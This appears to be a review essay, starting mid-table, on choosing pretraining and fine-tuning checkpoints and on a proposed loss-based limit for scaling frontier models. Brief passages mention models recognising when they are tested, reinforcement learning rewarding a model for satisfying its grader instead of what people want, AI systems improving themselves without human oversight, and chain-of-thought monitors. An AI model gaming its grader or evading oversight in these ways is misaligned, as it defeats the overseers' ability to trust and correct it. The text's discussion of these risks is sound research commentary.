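| Average | 2.500 | 2.500 |

Model B is better on short texts, but its loss stops falling after the first 8,000 tokens of a document. To check whether it uses the earlier text, the team can score the last 1,000 tokens twice, once with the whole document as context and once with only the preceding 2,000 tokens. If the loss is the same both times, the model gains nothing from the text before those 2,000 tokens. Every document should fill the whole context window, since otherwise the later positions would contain only text from the longest documents.

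The team can increase the number of experts in a mixture-of-experts model while measuring loss separately on worked mathematics solutions and on factual answers. If loss on the solutions starts to rise while validation loss is still falling, the model has too many experts for mathematics, or too little data for that number of experts.

A team can test flatness by adding a little random noise to the weights and measuring how much the loss rises. This works best for models with the same architecture. In many networks, rescaling the weights of some layers can make a minimum look flatter or sharper without changing any prediction.

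## Choosing checkpoints before and during fine-tuning

Most developers fine-tune a pretrained model before releasing it, so a team choosing a pretrained checkpoint needs to know how good the model will be after fine-tuning. The checkpoint's validation loss may not show this. The team also has to choose among the checkpoints saved during fine-tuning.

### Fifty models of the same size

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity identifies the better of two base models of the same size. They made 50 versions of a billion-parameter model by continuing its training for 100 billion tokens in different ways. The versions differed in their training objective, their mixture of sources, or the way the researchers filtered and labelled the text. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned every version on three groups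 of tasks and compared all 1,225 possible pairs. This is how often each indicator, measured before fine-tuning, picked the model that did better afterwards:

| Indicator | Commonsense | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans of text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Score on retrieval questions, from a few examples | 70% | 77% | 70% |

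Perplexity did worse than guessing, which would be right half the time. The training objectives probably explain much of this. Some versions were trained to fill in hidden spans of text, which earlier work had found helpful for fine-tuning. Ordinary perplexity measures left-to-right prediction, so it favours versions trained only on that. Choosing between two checkpoints of one run should be easier because they share an objective.

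Zeng and colleagues also trained a program to combine five indicators. It was right on 73% to 75% of pairs it had not seen, and its error rate was 57% to 64% lower than perplexity's. They suspect that it treated low perplexity as a bad sign. The program was less reliable when two models ended up close together, and they suggest using it to narrow a list of candidates.

Loss on more relevant text may better predict performance after fine-tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) fine-tuned three base models in the same way on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The models scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2%. Before fine-tuning, their respective losses on the decisive actions in recorded attempts at programming tasks were 0.149, 0.100 and 0.092 bits per byte, so models with lower loss scored higher. But a random ranking of three models would also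 be correct one time in six.

### More pretraining, worse fine-tuning

Pretraining for longer usually lowers the loss, but the later checkpoint can be worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. After instruction tuning, the later checkpoint scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks. They attribute the lower scores to the weights becoming more sensitive to any change as pretraining continues.

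A rough formula shows how that could happen. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d, the loss on the original kind of text rises by about

½ × h × d²

where h measures how sharply the loss curves around the checkpoint. Suppose extra pretraining lowers the loss by 0.010 nats but raises h from 2 to 3. If d is 0.2, fine-tuning adds 0.040 to the earlier checkpoint's loss and 0.060 to the later one's, so the later checkpoint ends up 0.010 worse. If d is only 0.1, fine-tuning adds 0.010 and 0.015, and the later checkpoint stays 0.005 ahead. With these invented numbers, the right checkpoint depends on how much the team plans to change the model.

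Learning-rate decay can also lower validation loss without improving the model after fine-tuning. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models with moderate decay or none generally had a higher validation loss than models whose rate had decayed to zero, but often performed as well or better after fine-tuning. A checkpoint from before the decay is therefore worth trying in fine-tuning, even if its validation loss is higher.

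Both results fit the idea that models at flat minima withstand fine-tuning better. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that three ways of reaching flatter minima improved results after post-training in models with 20 to 150 million parameters: a special optimiser, a higher learning rate and a shorter decay. Training OLMo-2-1B with the special optimiser for a short extra phase reduced forgetting during later mathematics training by 31%.

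Longer pretraining does not always do much damage. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of a model on one set of conversations. Later checkpoints had lower loss on held-out conversations from that set, while loss on a different set levelled off or got slightly worse. In head-to-head chat comparisons, the later checkpoints were about level with the final one, so the extra pretraining did little harm but also brought little benefit.

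Loss can also be a poor guide when a team continues training a model on new material. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes a pipeline for adapting models to Cantonese, including a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. In a learning-rate sweep on that model, the run with the best benchmark average had the second-highest final training loss. Part of the reason may be that training loss on the new text doesn't measure abilities the model loses elsewhere.

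### Sudden changes between checkpoints

Even a late checkpoint with a normal loss can be a poor one to fine-tune. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on simple problems with a misleading shortcut. In one test, the prompt contains worked arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, followed by the question 68 − 60. A model answers 4 if it continues the pattern and 8 if it does the subtraction.

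The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its pretraining loss and its results on common datasets did not swing this way. The researchers tested whether jitter from individual updates could explain the swings, but one more update hardly changed the model's answers, even at a high learning rate. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. The researchers suspect that general methods and shortcuts compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determine which the model uses.

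They then used the tests to pick a strong checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens and a weak one at 4.9 trillion, and fine-tuned both on mathematics. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% and the later one 29.8%. After more general fine-tuning, the earlier checkpoint was more robust to attacks in which a user writes the opening words of the model's answer (53% to 21%). It also generalised better than the final pretraining checkpoint.

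The 6.5-point gap isn't typical of two late checkpoints, because the researchers had looked for a pair that differed consistently. A single test would not have been enough to find such a pair, since a checkpoint that avoided a shortcut on one dataset often relied on it on another, although results agreed more across datasets in larger models.

Differences between checkpoints can stay hidden even after the first round of fine-tuning. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, split one pretraining run into six branches that differed only in their last 500 million tokens. After identical supervised fine-tuning, the branches were within about a point of each other on instruction following, refusals and general capability. Their results differed widely after the next stage of training, which was also identical across branches, both with preference optimisation, which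 trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning. A trial that ended after supervised fine-tuning would have missed the difference.

### Solution density

Another way to judge a checkpoint is by its solution density, a measure from *Neural Thickets* (2026). Unlike flatness, it measures what share of small random changes to the weights improve the model's score on a task. If 120 of 1,000 altered copies beat the original, the density is 12%.

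The researchers made 1,000 random changes to each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The share of changes that improved performance on a task rose with model size, though a change that helped on one task often hurt on another. In large models, improvements were so common that trying random changes and keeping the best ones worked as a form of post-training. A checkpoint that many random changes improve seems likely to be easy to improve by fine-tuning too.

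Solution density may not be a good guide to choosing checkpoints. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, but got similar or larger ones on most reasoning tasks without changing the weights. They added a random bias to the model's output scores, then selected among the resulting answers or took a vote. The gains therefore don't require better models nearby in weight space. Density also rises with model size, but this is weak support for using it to compare checkpoints from one run, since validation loss already ranks small and large models well.

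A small test can easily overstate density, the share of random changes that improve a model. Suppose a model scores 50% on 200 questions, and each random change flips ten answers, with each flip equally likely to fix an answer or break one. About 38% of the changed copies will score higher than the original, even though the changes did nothing useful. A team should count only improvements that persist on new questions.

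### Brain recordings and molecules

Some of the clearest cases where loss falls while transfer gets worse come from models trained on scientific data. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) covers models pretrained to fill in hidden parts of EEG recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. The researchers fine-tuned checkpoints on 23 tasks, such as recognising sleep stages. One model with 46 million parameters averaged 59.05% at its best checkpoint, from epoch 29 of a 50-epoch schedule, and 57.07% at the last one tested. They chose the best checkpoint using the same scores they report, so the true difference is probably somewhat smaller.

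The method of adaptation also mattered. The researchers compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains only a simple classifier on the model's output. In 80 of the 325 possible pairs of the 26 pretrained models, which model was better depended on the method. A team therefore can't tell which checkpoint is best until it decides how it will adapt the model.

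Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, pretrained models on molecules written as strings of symbols and tested them on 36 tasks of predicting chemical properties. They changed model size, amount of data and length of training separately. Validation loss fell every time, but results on the tasks varied:

- Larger models generally did better.
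- More data helped at first, up to about 2.7 billion tokens, and then brought little gain or made results worse.
- With longer training, fine-tuned results soon levelled off and linear probing got worse. Results peaked before the model had finished its first pass through the data.

Across the 17 checkpoints of that last experiment, lower loss correlated with higher linear-probing error on 26 of the 36 tasks. The model's loss on the molecules in the tasks also kept falling, so the problem wasn't that the molecules were unfamiliar. A measure of flatness did not predict the results reliably either.

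These models are tiny compared with language models, and predicting a molecule's properties is further from pretraining than answering questions is from predicting text. But the pattern matches what Zeng and colleagues set out to test. Loss ranks models of different sizes fairly well but is much less dependable for ranking models of the same size.

### InstructGPT and LIMA

The other decision comes during fine-tuning, when a team chooses which of the run's checkpoints to keep. Developers had reason from the start to distrust validation loss for this choice. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) cites two early cases in which loss and the quality of a model's answers diverged.

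When OpenAI fine-tuned InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, validation loss began to rise after one epoch of supervised training, but people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs and chose the checkpoint using a reward model, a separate network trained to predict human preferences. In 2023, a team led by Meta made LIMA by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model on only 1,000 examples. The team found that perplexity did not track the quality of the answers, and picked checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

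### Keeping the last checkpoint

Chang and colleagues measured how choosing a checkpoint by validation loss affects accuracy. They used 75 fine-tuning runs of models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, mostly on small sets of mathematics problems, with 10 to 31 checkpoints saved per run. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was on average 0.76 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval 0.22 to 1.32). When the two differed, the lowest-loss checkpoint was always the earlier one, so choosing by loss amounted to stopping too soon.

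They also tried two rules based on the answers that the models wrote. One keeps the checkpoint with the most correct answers on the validation questions. The other doesn't need correct answers. It finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints, then keeps the checkpoint that gives that answer most often. Here is how each rule compared with keeping the last checkpoint, in percentage points of accuracy on separate test questions:

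| Rule | Mathematics, 60 runs | Commonsense, 12 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest validation loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |
| Most correct answers | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement | +0.15 | +0.12 |

The two rules based on answers clearly beat choosing by loss, but neither clearly beat doing nothing, since the intervals for that comparison all include zero.

The lack of a gain is surprising, since the best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points. Part of that gap is luck, and a validation set of about 300 questions is too small to detect the rest. A score of 70% on 305 questions has a standard error of 2.6 points, though a paired comparison of two checkpoints is more precise. In mathematics, enlarging the validation set from 32 examples to about 310 did help when checkpoints were chosen by correct answers, with a gain of 0.32 points. The gain was only 0.05 points when they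 were chosen by loss, so noise in the loss was probably not the main problem with that method there.

### Why loss can still choose between runs

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, reach a more favourable conclusion about validation loss. At Baseten, a company that helps customers run AI models, they fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama models on four customers' datasets and scored the output with automatic judges they had built with each customer. Among runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, lower validation loss tended to accompany higher judged quality, with rank correlations between −0.38 and −0.88.

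If losses and scores are roughly normally distributed, those correlations mean that the run with the lower loss scored better in about 63% to 85% of pairs. The low end is only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. Comparing losses did not work across model families, and when losses were equal, flatness did not reliably help identify the better run.

The two studies compare different things. Chang and colleagues compare checkpoints along one run, while O'Neill and colleagues compare one run with another. These invented figures for two runs with different learning rates agree with both:

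| | Run A, loss | Run A, accuracy | Run B, loss | Run B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 0.50 | 60% | 0.58 | 54% |
| Epoch 2 | 0.48 | 63% | 0.55 | 57% |
| Epoch 3 | 0.52 | 65% | 0.59 | 59% |

Within each run, loss is lowest at epoch 2, but stopping there gives up 2 points of accuracy. At every epoch, though, run A has both the lower loss and the higher accuracy. Overconfidence can raise the loss late in a run while accuracy improves. But two runs of equal length are probably about equally overconfident, so the difference in their losses mostly reflects how well each has learned the task.

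Validation loss also suits O'Neill and colleagues' set-up unusually well. Their main sweeps trained for a single epoch, which leaves little time for overfitting. Their training examples came from a program that revised each answer until it passed the customer's evaluation, so a model that predicts those answers well is likely to score well with the judge. In mathematics, by contrast, a correct solution may differ from the reference.

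When O'Neill and colleagues trained for more epochs, validation loss started to rise after about two. Judged quality did not improve after that, and the models got worse at following general instructions. Unlike in InstructGPT, stopping near the lowest loss would not have reduced quality on these tasks. The benefit of training past the minimum seems to depend on the task, so a team should check it on its own data before training for longer.

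### When reinforcement learning comes next

The fine-tuned checkpoint with the best score can be a bad one to hand on to reinforcement learning. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of g answers to each problem, and training reinforces those that do better than the group's average. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, the expected variance of the rewards within a group is

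p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

as Aphale and Liu, in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, show. With eight answers, it is 0.219 when p is 0.5 and only 0.009 when p is 0.01. In the second case, all eight answers are wrong 92% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

Too much fine-tuning can make a model give nearly the same answer every time on many problems. Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model for between one and about six epochs before reinforcement learning with GRPO. After GRPO, the share of problems the model could solve within ten attempts fell from 81% with the least fine-tuning to 48% with the most. Models that scored higher before GRPO tended to do worse after it.

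Validation loss may be a better guide to how well a checkpoint will respond to reinforcement learning than to its accuracy. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* found that held-out loss predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than fine-tuning scores did, according to *TailSFT* (2026). *SignalReasoner* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.684 during fine-tuning and then rose to about 0.71. The last checkpoint was a noticeably worse starting point for reinforcement learning than an earlier one. A plausible explanation is that the overconfidence that raises the loss also reduces the variety of the model's answers.

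A more direct test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose one checkpoint always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others, while a second solves every problem 30% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 30%, but pass@8 is 30% for the first and 94% for the second. The second therefore gives reinforcement learning correct answers to reinforce on far more problems.

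*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports this effect in robots. Among checkpoints with similar pass@1, pass@k with a large k better predicted success after reinforcement learning. Checkpoints chosen by a criterion combining coverage and reliability outperformed later ones with lower error on held-out actions. However, pass@k did not rank all checkpoints correctly. When a much earlier checkpoint had a lower pass@1, the better choice depended on the task and on how much more training the robot would get.

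### A rule for each decision

To choose a pretrained checkpoint, a team should put a few candidates through a short version of the planned post-training and keep the one that does best. The candidates should include the final checkpoint, one from just before the learning-rate decay, and one or two from earlier in the run. Validation loss can rule out checkpoints that are far behind others at the same stage of decay. The trial should use the same fine-tuning learning rate as the real run and include any reinforcement learning planned for it. With a tenth of the data and two seeds each, trying four candidates takes about 80% of the compute of one full post-training run. If the differences between candidates are no larger than those between seeds, the team can keep the final checkpoint.

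The team should choose the learning rate and other fine-tuning settings by comparing the validation losses of complete runs of equal length, then keep the last checkpoint of the best run. It should switch to an earlier checkpoint only if that checkpoint's written answers are better by more than the noise on questions not used to pick it. If reinforcement learning comes next, the team should also save checkpoints from around the lowest validation loss, measure pass@k on each, and start short reinforcement learning runs from the two with the highest pass@k.

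## Using loss to limit how far frontier models are scaled

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get. Under the limits that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed in November 2026, a company would instead have to stop scaling once its loss was low enough, and its rivals would have to stop at the same point. This would work only if losses were comparable between companies that use different data and tokenisers, and if loss reflected how capable their finished models are.

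### OpenAI's proposal

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central paragraph, in which Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities mainly come from models getting better at predicting text. A loss-based measure could therefore track general intelligence even if AI systems do much of the development work. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once base models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's held-out code, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects today's methods of auditing models to work less well, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested.

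He wants developers to agree, by the time anyone first uses such models, on how to evaluate them and how to attack the safety arguments made for them. Developers could cross the first of the common limits only after reaching a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes down.

At the pace of 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's loss would have taken about 11 months to cross the window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the pace since early 2026, it would take less than seven weeks, which leaves little time to agree on anything after the first model enters the window.

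According to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), Pachocki names four difficulties with the idea: comparison between companies, detachment from evaluations that developers can act on, advances outside pretraining, and an unknown floor.

A limit on loss would need a unit that allows fair comparison between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's tokeniser produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would have a lower loss per token than equally good OpenAI models and look closer to the limit. Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove most of the difference, and OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for it was not hard. The companies would also need a shared test set, preferably one that is about equally similar to each company's training data. Larsen and colleagues think a third party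 could make one fairly easily.

The disconnect between loss and evaluations is harder to fix. Developers can't tell from a loss of 0.69 whether a model can, say, break into computer systems, so they don't know what to test or guard against. Abilities can appear at a threshold that nobody knew about beforehand. thezvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

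The floor is the irreducible loss of the test text. Suppose a model lowers the loss from 0.72 to 0.70. That removes a sixth of the reducible loss if the floor is 0.60, but only about a twentieth if the floor is 0.30. Without knowing the floor, developers can't tell how much room for improvement a limit would leave.

### How fast OpenAI's loss has fallen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an analysis of OpenAI's chart two days after the proposal. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint:

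L(t) = a − 0.022·t − 0.134·max(0, t − t₀)

Here t is the release date in years and t₀ is the breakpoint, which the fit puts in February 2026. After that date, the extra term raises the yearly fall in loss from 0.022 nats to 0.156, 7.1 times as fast. By this fit, the loss fell by about 0.12 nats in the nine months to November 2026, compared with less than 0.07 in the previous three years. The chart also includes an unreleased internal model, which METR left out of the fit.

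The figure of seven is not very firm. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says METR puts the ratio at roughly four to ten, depending on the fit. The ratio varies so much because the earlier slope is close to zero. With the later slope unchanged, an earlier slope of 0.030 instead of 0.022 would lower the ratio to about five, and a slope of 0.016 would raise it to nearly ten. The fit also uses four constants to describe at most 13 points.

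The bend could have several causes, the obvious one being that OpenAI actually got faster at improving its base models. thezvi takes the chart as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a less dramatic account and calls it the null hypothesis to beat. By this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem, so two years of ordinary research and unused computing power paid off at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three or four months, so there was time for further scaling in between.

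thezvi observes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 had similar losses on the chart, which fits gw's account well. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in early 2025, so part of the fall in 2026 only took the company back to a loss it had already reached.

In both accounts the models improved, but if OpenAI was clearing a backlog, the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone, whereas if its research has become faster, the steep slope should continue. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish between the two accounts. If the 2026 models lie on the curve of the earlier ones, OpenAI mostly used more compute, and if they lie below it, OpenAI's methods or data improved too.

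thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though thezvi doubts it. Ord argues that the test text is code, and recent models have trained with more emphasis on code. Part of the fall in loss may therefore reflect training data that look more like the test text.

The tokeniser may also have distorted the earlier part of the curve. OpenAI switched to one with a larger vocabulary when it released GPT-4o in 2024, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for this. If the new tokeniser fits, say, 3% more code into each token, the loss per token of a model of unchanged quality would be about 3% higher, or 0.024 nats at a loss of 0.8. That increase would cancel about a year of progress at the earlier rate, making progress before 2026 look slower than it was. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers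 again.

OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out set is small. Its size probably did not cause the bend, because every model was evaluated on the same text. But a small sample of one company's code may not represent other code well, let alone other kinds of text.

### Why capability did not speed up at the same time

If base models improved so much in 2026, one might expect benchmark results to have risen faster too. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, and METR has a similar index. According to Techkoll, neither shows a break in trend in early 2026.

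Two years earlier, the mismatch was in the opposite direction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the growth of the best ECI score to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, but OpenAI's loss was almost flat at that time.

According to Techkoll, three METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December. They suggested that models differ both in the quality of their base model and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Better use of these tokens can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, and the balance between the two sources of progress has varied among OpenAI's models.

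Here is how the explanation could work, with invented numbers. Before 2026, OpenAI's models gain 15 index points a year, 3 from better base models and 12 from better use of output tokens. From 2026 on, better base models contribute 10 points a year and better use of output tokens contributes 5. The loss curve bends sharply, but the index keeps rising at the same rate.

This explanation requires gains from output tokens to have slowed at about the time that pretraining sped up. That might happen if a company moved people and chips from work on output tokens to pretraining, but it would be quite a coincidence for the two changes to cancel out so closely. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its research reports. Alternatively, some of the fall in loss may have come from better prediction of code like OpenAI's own, which would do little to raise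 an index of many benchmarks.

### Reinforcement learning and Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which included Anthropic's own loss curve. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. The two companies used different test sets, so the curves do not show which has the better base models.

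Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He also wants to work with other companies on shared measures to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. He objects to limits based on loss mainly because they ignore reinforcement learning, so a company could do ten times as much of it without getting any closer to the limit.

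Pretraining loss can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, one of the company's first reasoning models. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. The scores appear to be ECI points. If so, the 22-point gap is about 16 months of progress at the frontier trend that Epoch calculated.

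Benchmark trends at the two companies support the same conclusion. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, argues that the industry's acceleration that year was OpenAI's alone. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but they did by about the same amount in late 2025. If progress had doubled in speed both times for everyone, it would now be four times as fast as before, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore suspects that each company sped up only once, when it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. However, the data for individual companies are sparse and noisy.

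Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task, which could explain the exception. Epoch cautions that, within the same few months, models began to write out their reasoning and companies used more compute for both reinforcement learning and answering questions, so the trend alone isn't enough to tell how much each change contributed.

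A limit on loss could also change what companies do. Lorica reports Anthropic's concerns that a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and time to find better ways to train models. Christiano and others have warned that reinforcement learning can reward a model for satisfying its grader instead of doing what people want, so a limit that pushed companies towards it might make their models less safe at a given level of ability.

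### How much a limit might slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how fast models improve when their base loss stays the same. The study, published on 30 November, covers 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. All have downloadable weights, so Ivanov could measure each base model's loss directly, on text newer than anything the models had trained on. He adjusted the losses for differences between tokenisers and fitted

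ECI = a + b·loss + c·date

where the date is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient c is the yearly gain for models with equal base loss. Suppose one model came out a year after another, has a lower loss and scores 12 points higher. If b implies that the lower loss is worth 5.1 points, the regression attributes the other 6.9 to the passage of time.

Ivanov estimated that c, the rate of progress at fixed loss, was 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed loss was 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%). If a limit on loss slowed progress to that rate, gains that now take a year would take about 23 months, with a range of 16 months to almost three years.

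The formula explained 90% of the variation in scores, but it can't show what caused the gains at fixed loss. The causes include better post-training, more reasoning per question, and any improvement in base models that loss on the test text did not capture. Newer models tend to have lower losses, which makes the effects of loss and date hard to separate. If loss is a noisy measure of base-model quality, the regression will underestimate the effect of that quality and overestimate the effect of date, so the 52% figure will be too high. Looking at a single company's models could change the result considerably, although 52% stayed within the error bars.

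Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection. The results correlated strongly, so the choice of test text mattered little. He takes this as a sign that OpenAI's use of code is not a serious problem. The correlation is somewhat reassuring, but it does not rule out that OpenAI's models improved more on code than on other text in 2026.

Ivanov concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result carries over to the leading closed models, which he considers far from certain. The slowdown would be smaller if companies under a limit put more effort into post-training, as they probably would. But it could also be larger than half, because the 19 models come from a period when companies were free to train better base models, and reinforcement learning might bring diminishing gains on a base model that can't improve.

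### Unused progress and gaming

Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, analysed a simple version of the proposal in which companies train no models with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They support it, but think other ways of slowing AI development would be better. They find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build smarter AI systems despite the limit.

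They also worry about research that companies complete but don't use. Suppose a company holds its loss at 0.70 nats for a year while its researchers find improvements that would lower it by 0.10. When the limit ends, its next model could go straight to 0.60, without any of the intermediate models that would have given people time to notice new risks. The same could happen if a company broke its commitment, or if someone stole the methods and used them elsewhere.

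Almost any way of slowing AI development stores up some unused progress, so this objection is not decisive. Larsen and colleagues argue that stored progress does net harm only if the faster progress it later allows outweighs the time gained. A limit on loss stores up slightly less than a limit on all capabilities would, because post-training can continue. Larsen and colleagues would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on better pretraining methods.

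Under a limit, companies would gain from gaming the measurement so that their loss looks too high. In ordinary research, developers have to guard against fooling themselves with flaws, such as leaked test text, that make the loss look too low. Ivanov notes, as do Larsen and colleagues, that a model's measured loss can be made much worse without making the model less capable. The obvious tricks would be easy to spot, but subtler ones may exist.

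Larsen and colleagues therefore want competent auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train a model briefly to bring out abilities its developer has hidden. In the post, Pachocki does not say who would judge compliance. Even an honest auditor would find some cases hard, such as a company changing its tokeniser or no longer training models to predict the next token. The rules would also have to specify when in the learning-rate decay to measure the loss, since a model's loss can be above the limit before the decay and below it soon afterwards.

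In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, the AI safety commentator Zach Stein-Perlman says perplexity is very easy to game. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he concedes that deliberately sabotaging the loss on a given dataset would be trivial. He would prefer to stop all training until companies agree on rules.

### Limits on compute

The main alternative to limiting loss is to limit compute. A company can calculate a training run's compute before the run starts, but it can only forecast the loss. Compute is also easier to define, and a company can't make a run look smaller by changing the tokeniser.

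A fixed limit on compute per run gets weaker as training methods improve. Patel and Han found that better data and models between 2019 and 2025 were together worth up to about a 44-fold increase in compute in small runs, which is equivalent to raising the limit about 1.9-fold every year. A limit on loss does not weaken like this, because a more efficient company reaches it with less compute. thezvi quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who for this reason thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone.

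But a loss limit would need very precise measurement. In the scaling formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted, lowering the loss by 0.01 nats at 10²⁵ FLOP takes nearly twice the compute. The constants would differ for OpenAI's code, but if they were similar, an error of 0.01 nats in comparing two companies' models could let one company use about twice as much compute as the other.

Compute limits can also cover more than pretraining. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities. Such a limit could cover reinforcement learning and the experiments that lead to better methods, both of which a loss limit leaves out. Stein-Perlman similarly prefers compute caps because he thinks that limiting only the models that companies train allows better methods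 to accumulate.

The difficulty is deciding what counts. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but Westover and Sheffield want to exempt some work so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety research and giving outsiders access to models. Companies would then have a reason to relabel capabilities work as exempt. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up AI progress, and they ignore activities that use little compute.

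A company could be subject to both a loss limit and a compute budget. The loss limit would restrict a very efficient pretraining run that stayed within the compute budget, and the compute budget would restrict reinforcement learning on a base model whose loss stayed above the limit. Larsen and colleagues likewise see perplexity limits as one possible part of a wider set of restrictions.
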